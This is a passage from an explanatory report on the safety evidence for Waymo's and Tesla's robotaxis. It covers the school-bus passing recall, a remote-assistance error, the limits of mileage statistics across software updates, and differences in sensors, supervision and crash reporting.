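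Driving past a stopped school bus is illegal, and Waymo says its validation layer tests for violations of traffic law. Waymo described the layer publicly in December 2025, and the recall report doesn't mention it. If the layer was already working in these cars that autumn, it may have had no rule for this case or relied on the same wrong prediction.

Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025 and said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. According to The Straits Times, the district had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall or soon after, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. In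 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo completed it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, so in this case the fallback to a human led to the violation.

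### Old miles and new software

Koopman warned that Waymo's safety data would not carry over to a car rebuilt around end-to-end learning. The school-bus fault followed a much smaller change. After Waymo altered a prediction method, features that had been in the cars for some time began to make them break the law. Waymo's 271.3 million miles also cover a period when it moved from many specialized models to fewer, larger ones, so the average safety record over those miles may not describe the software now on the road.

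Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who take a stricter view, estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again if engineers changed a single line of the planning code. Few people would apply that standard to every minor update, and the argument supports the formal rules that Mobileye recommends. Counting only the miles from the latest release can also leave too little evidence to judge its safety. Human drivers would have about one crash with a serious injury or death in 5 million miles, so a release that drove that far without one could still be no safer than they are.

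Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* sets out twelve criteria that the company applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles before release. They include whether the system meets its requirements and whether monitoring would catch new risks. Assessing each major change this way is a better safeguard than relying on miles driven before the change. However, if Waymo applied the criteria to the August 2025 release, they did not reveal the school-bus fault. Waymo's monitoring found it within weeks.

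### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's early robotaxi record looks much worse than Waymo's. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and put this at four to eight times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. That ratio may be too high or too low. Robotaxi companies must report even light contact that most people would never report, which raises the ratio. But human safety monitors accompanied these cars, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes, and may have prevented other crashes.

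Later figures are more favourable to Tesla. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the only two reported incidents in one month of summer 2026 involved human drivers who hit a stationary robotaxi. That July, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). By October, it claimed zero injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles, according to *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (AutoGuide, 2026), an article written partly with AI.

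Waymo's human benchmark for Austin implies about ten crashes with an injury over 3.11 million miles, so Tesla's cars would be very unlikely to have none if they drove like average people on similar streets. At Waymo's own Austin rate, the expected number is about 1.6, with about a 20 per cent chance of none. Taken at face value, Tesla's claim is therefore consistent with a system as safe as Waymo's, or one that is somewhat safer or less safe.

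The two records differ in too many other ways to show which architecture is safer:

- **Sensors and maps.** Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras. If a Waymo car stops for a pedestrian in fog, the radar may deserve the credit instead of the validation layer.
- **Roads.** Tesla's driverless cars work mainly in limited areas at low speed. The median speed before the crash in its 43 robotaxi reports is 1 mph and the highest is 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays an analysis by Electrek.
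- **Supervision.** Tesla's remote staff can drive a car, and five of its reported crashes happened while they were doing so, as UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) reports. Waymo says its remote staff give only advice, which the car can reject, apart from a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph that it has used only in training.
- **Reporting.** Tesla's count of 3.11 million miles leaves out trips with safety monitors. It also leaves out test cars with human drivers, which had four crashes in September 2026, two of them with minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the software did.

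A company could measure what a validation layer contributes by running the same learned driver through the same simulated scenes with the layer on and off, then counting collisions, traffic violations and needless stops. Waymo has both a simulator and a validation layer, but it reports no such comparison in its two posts.
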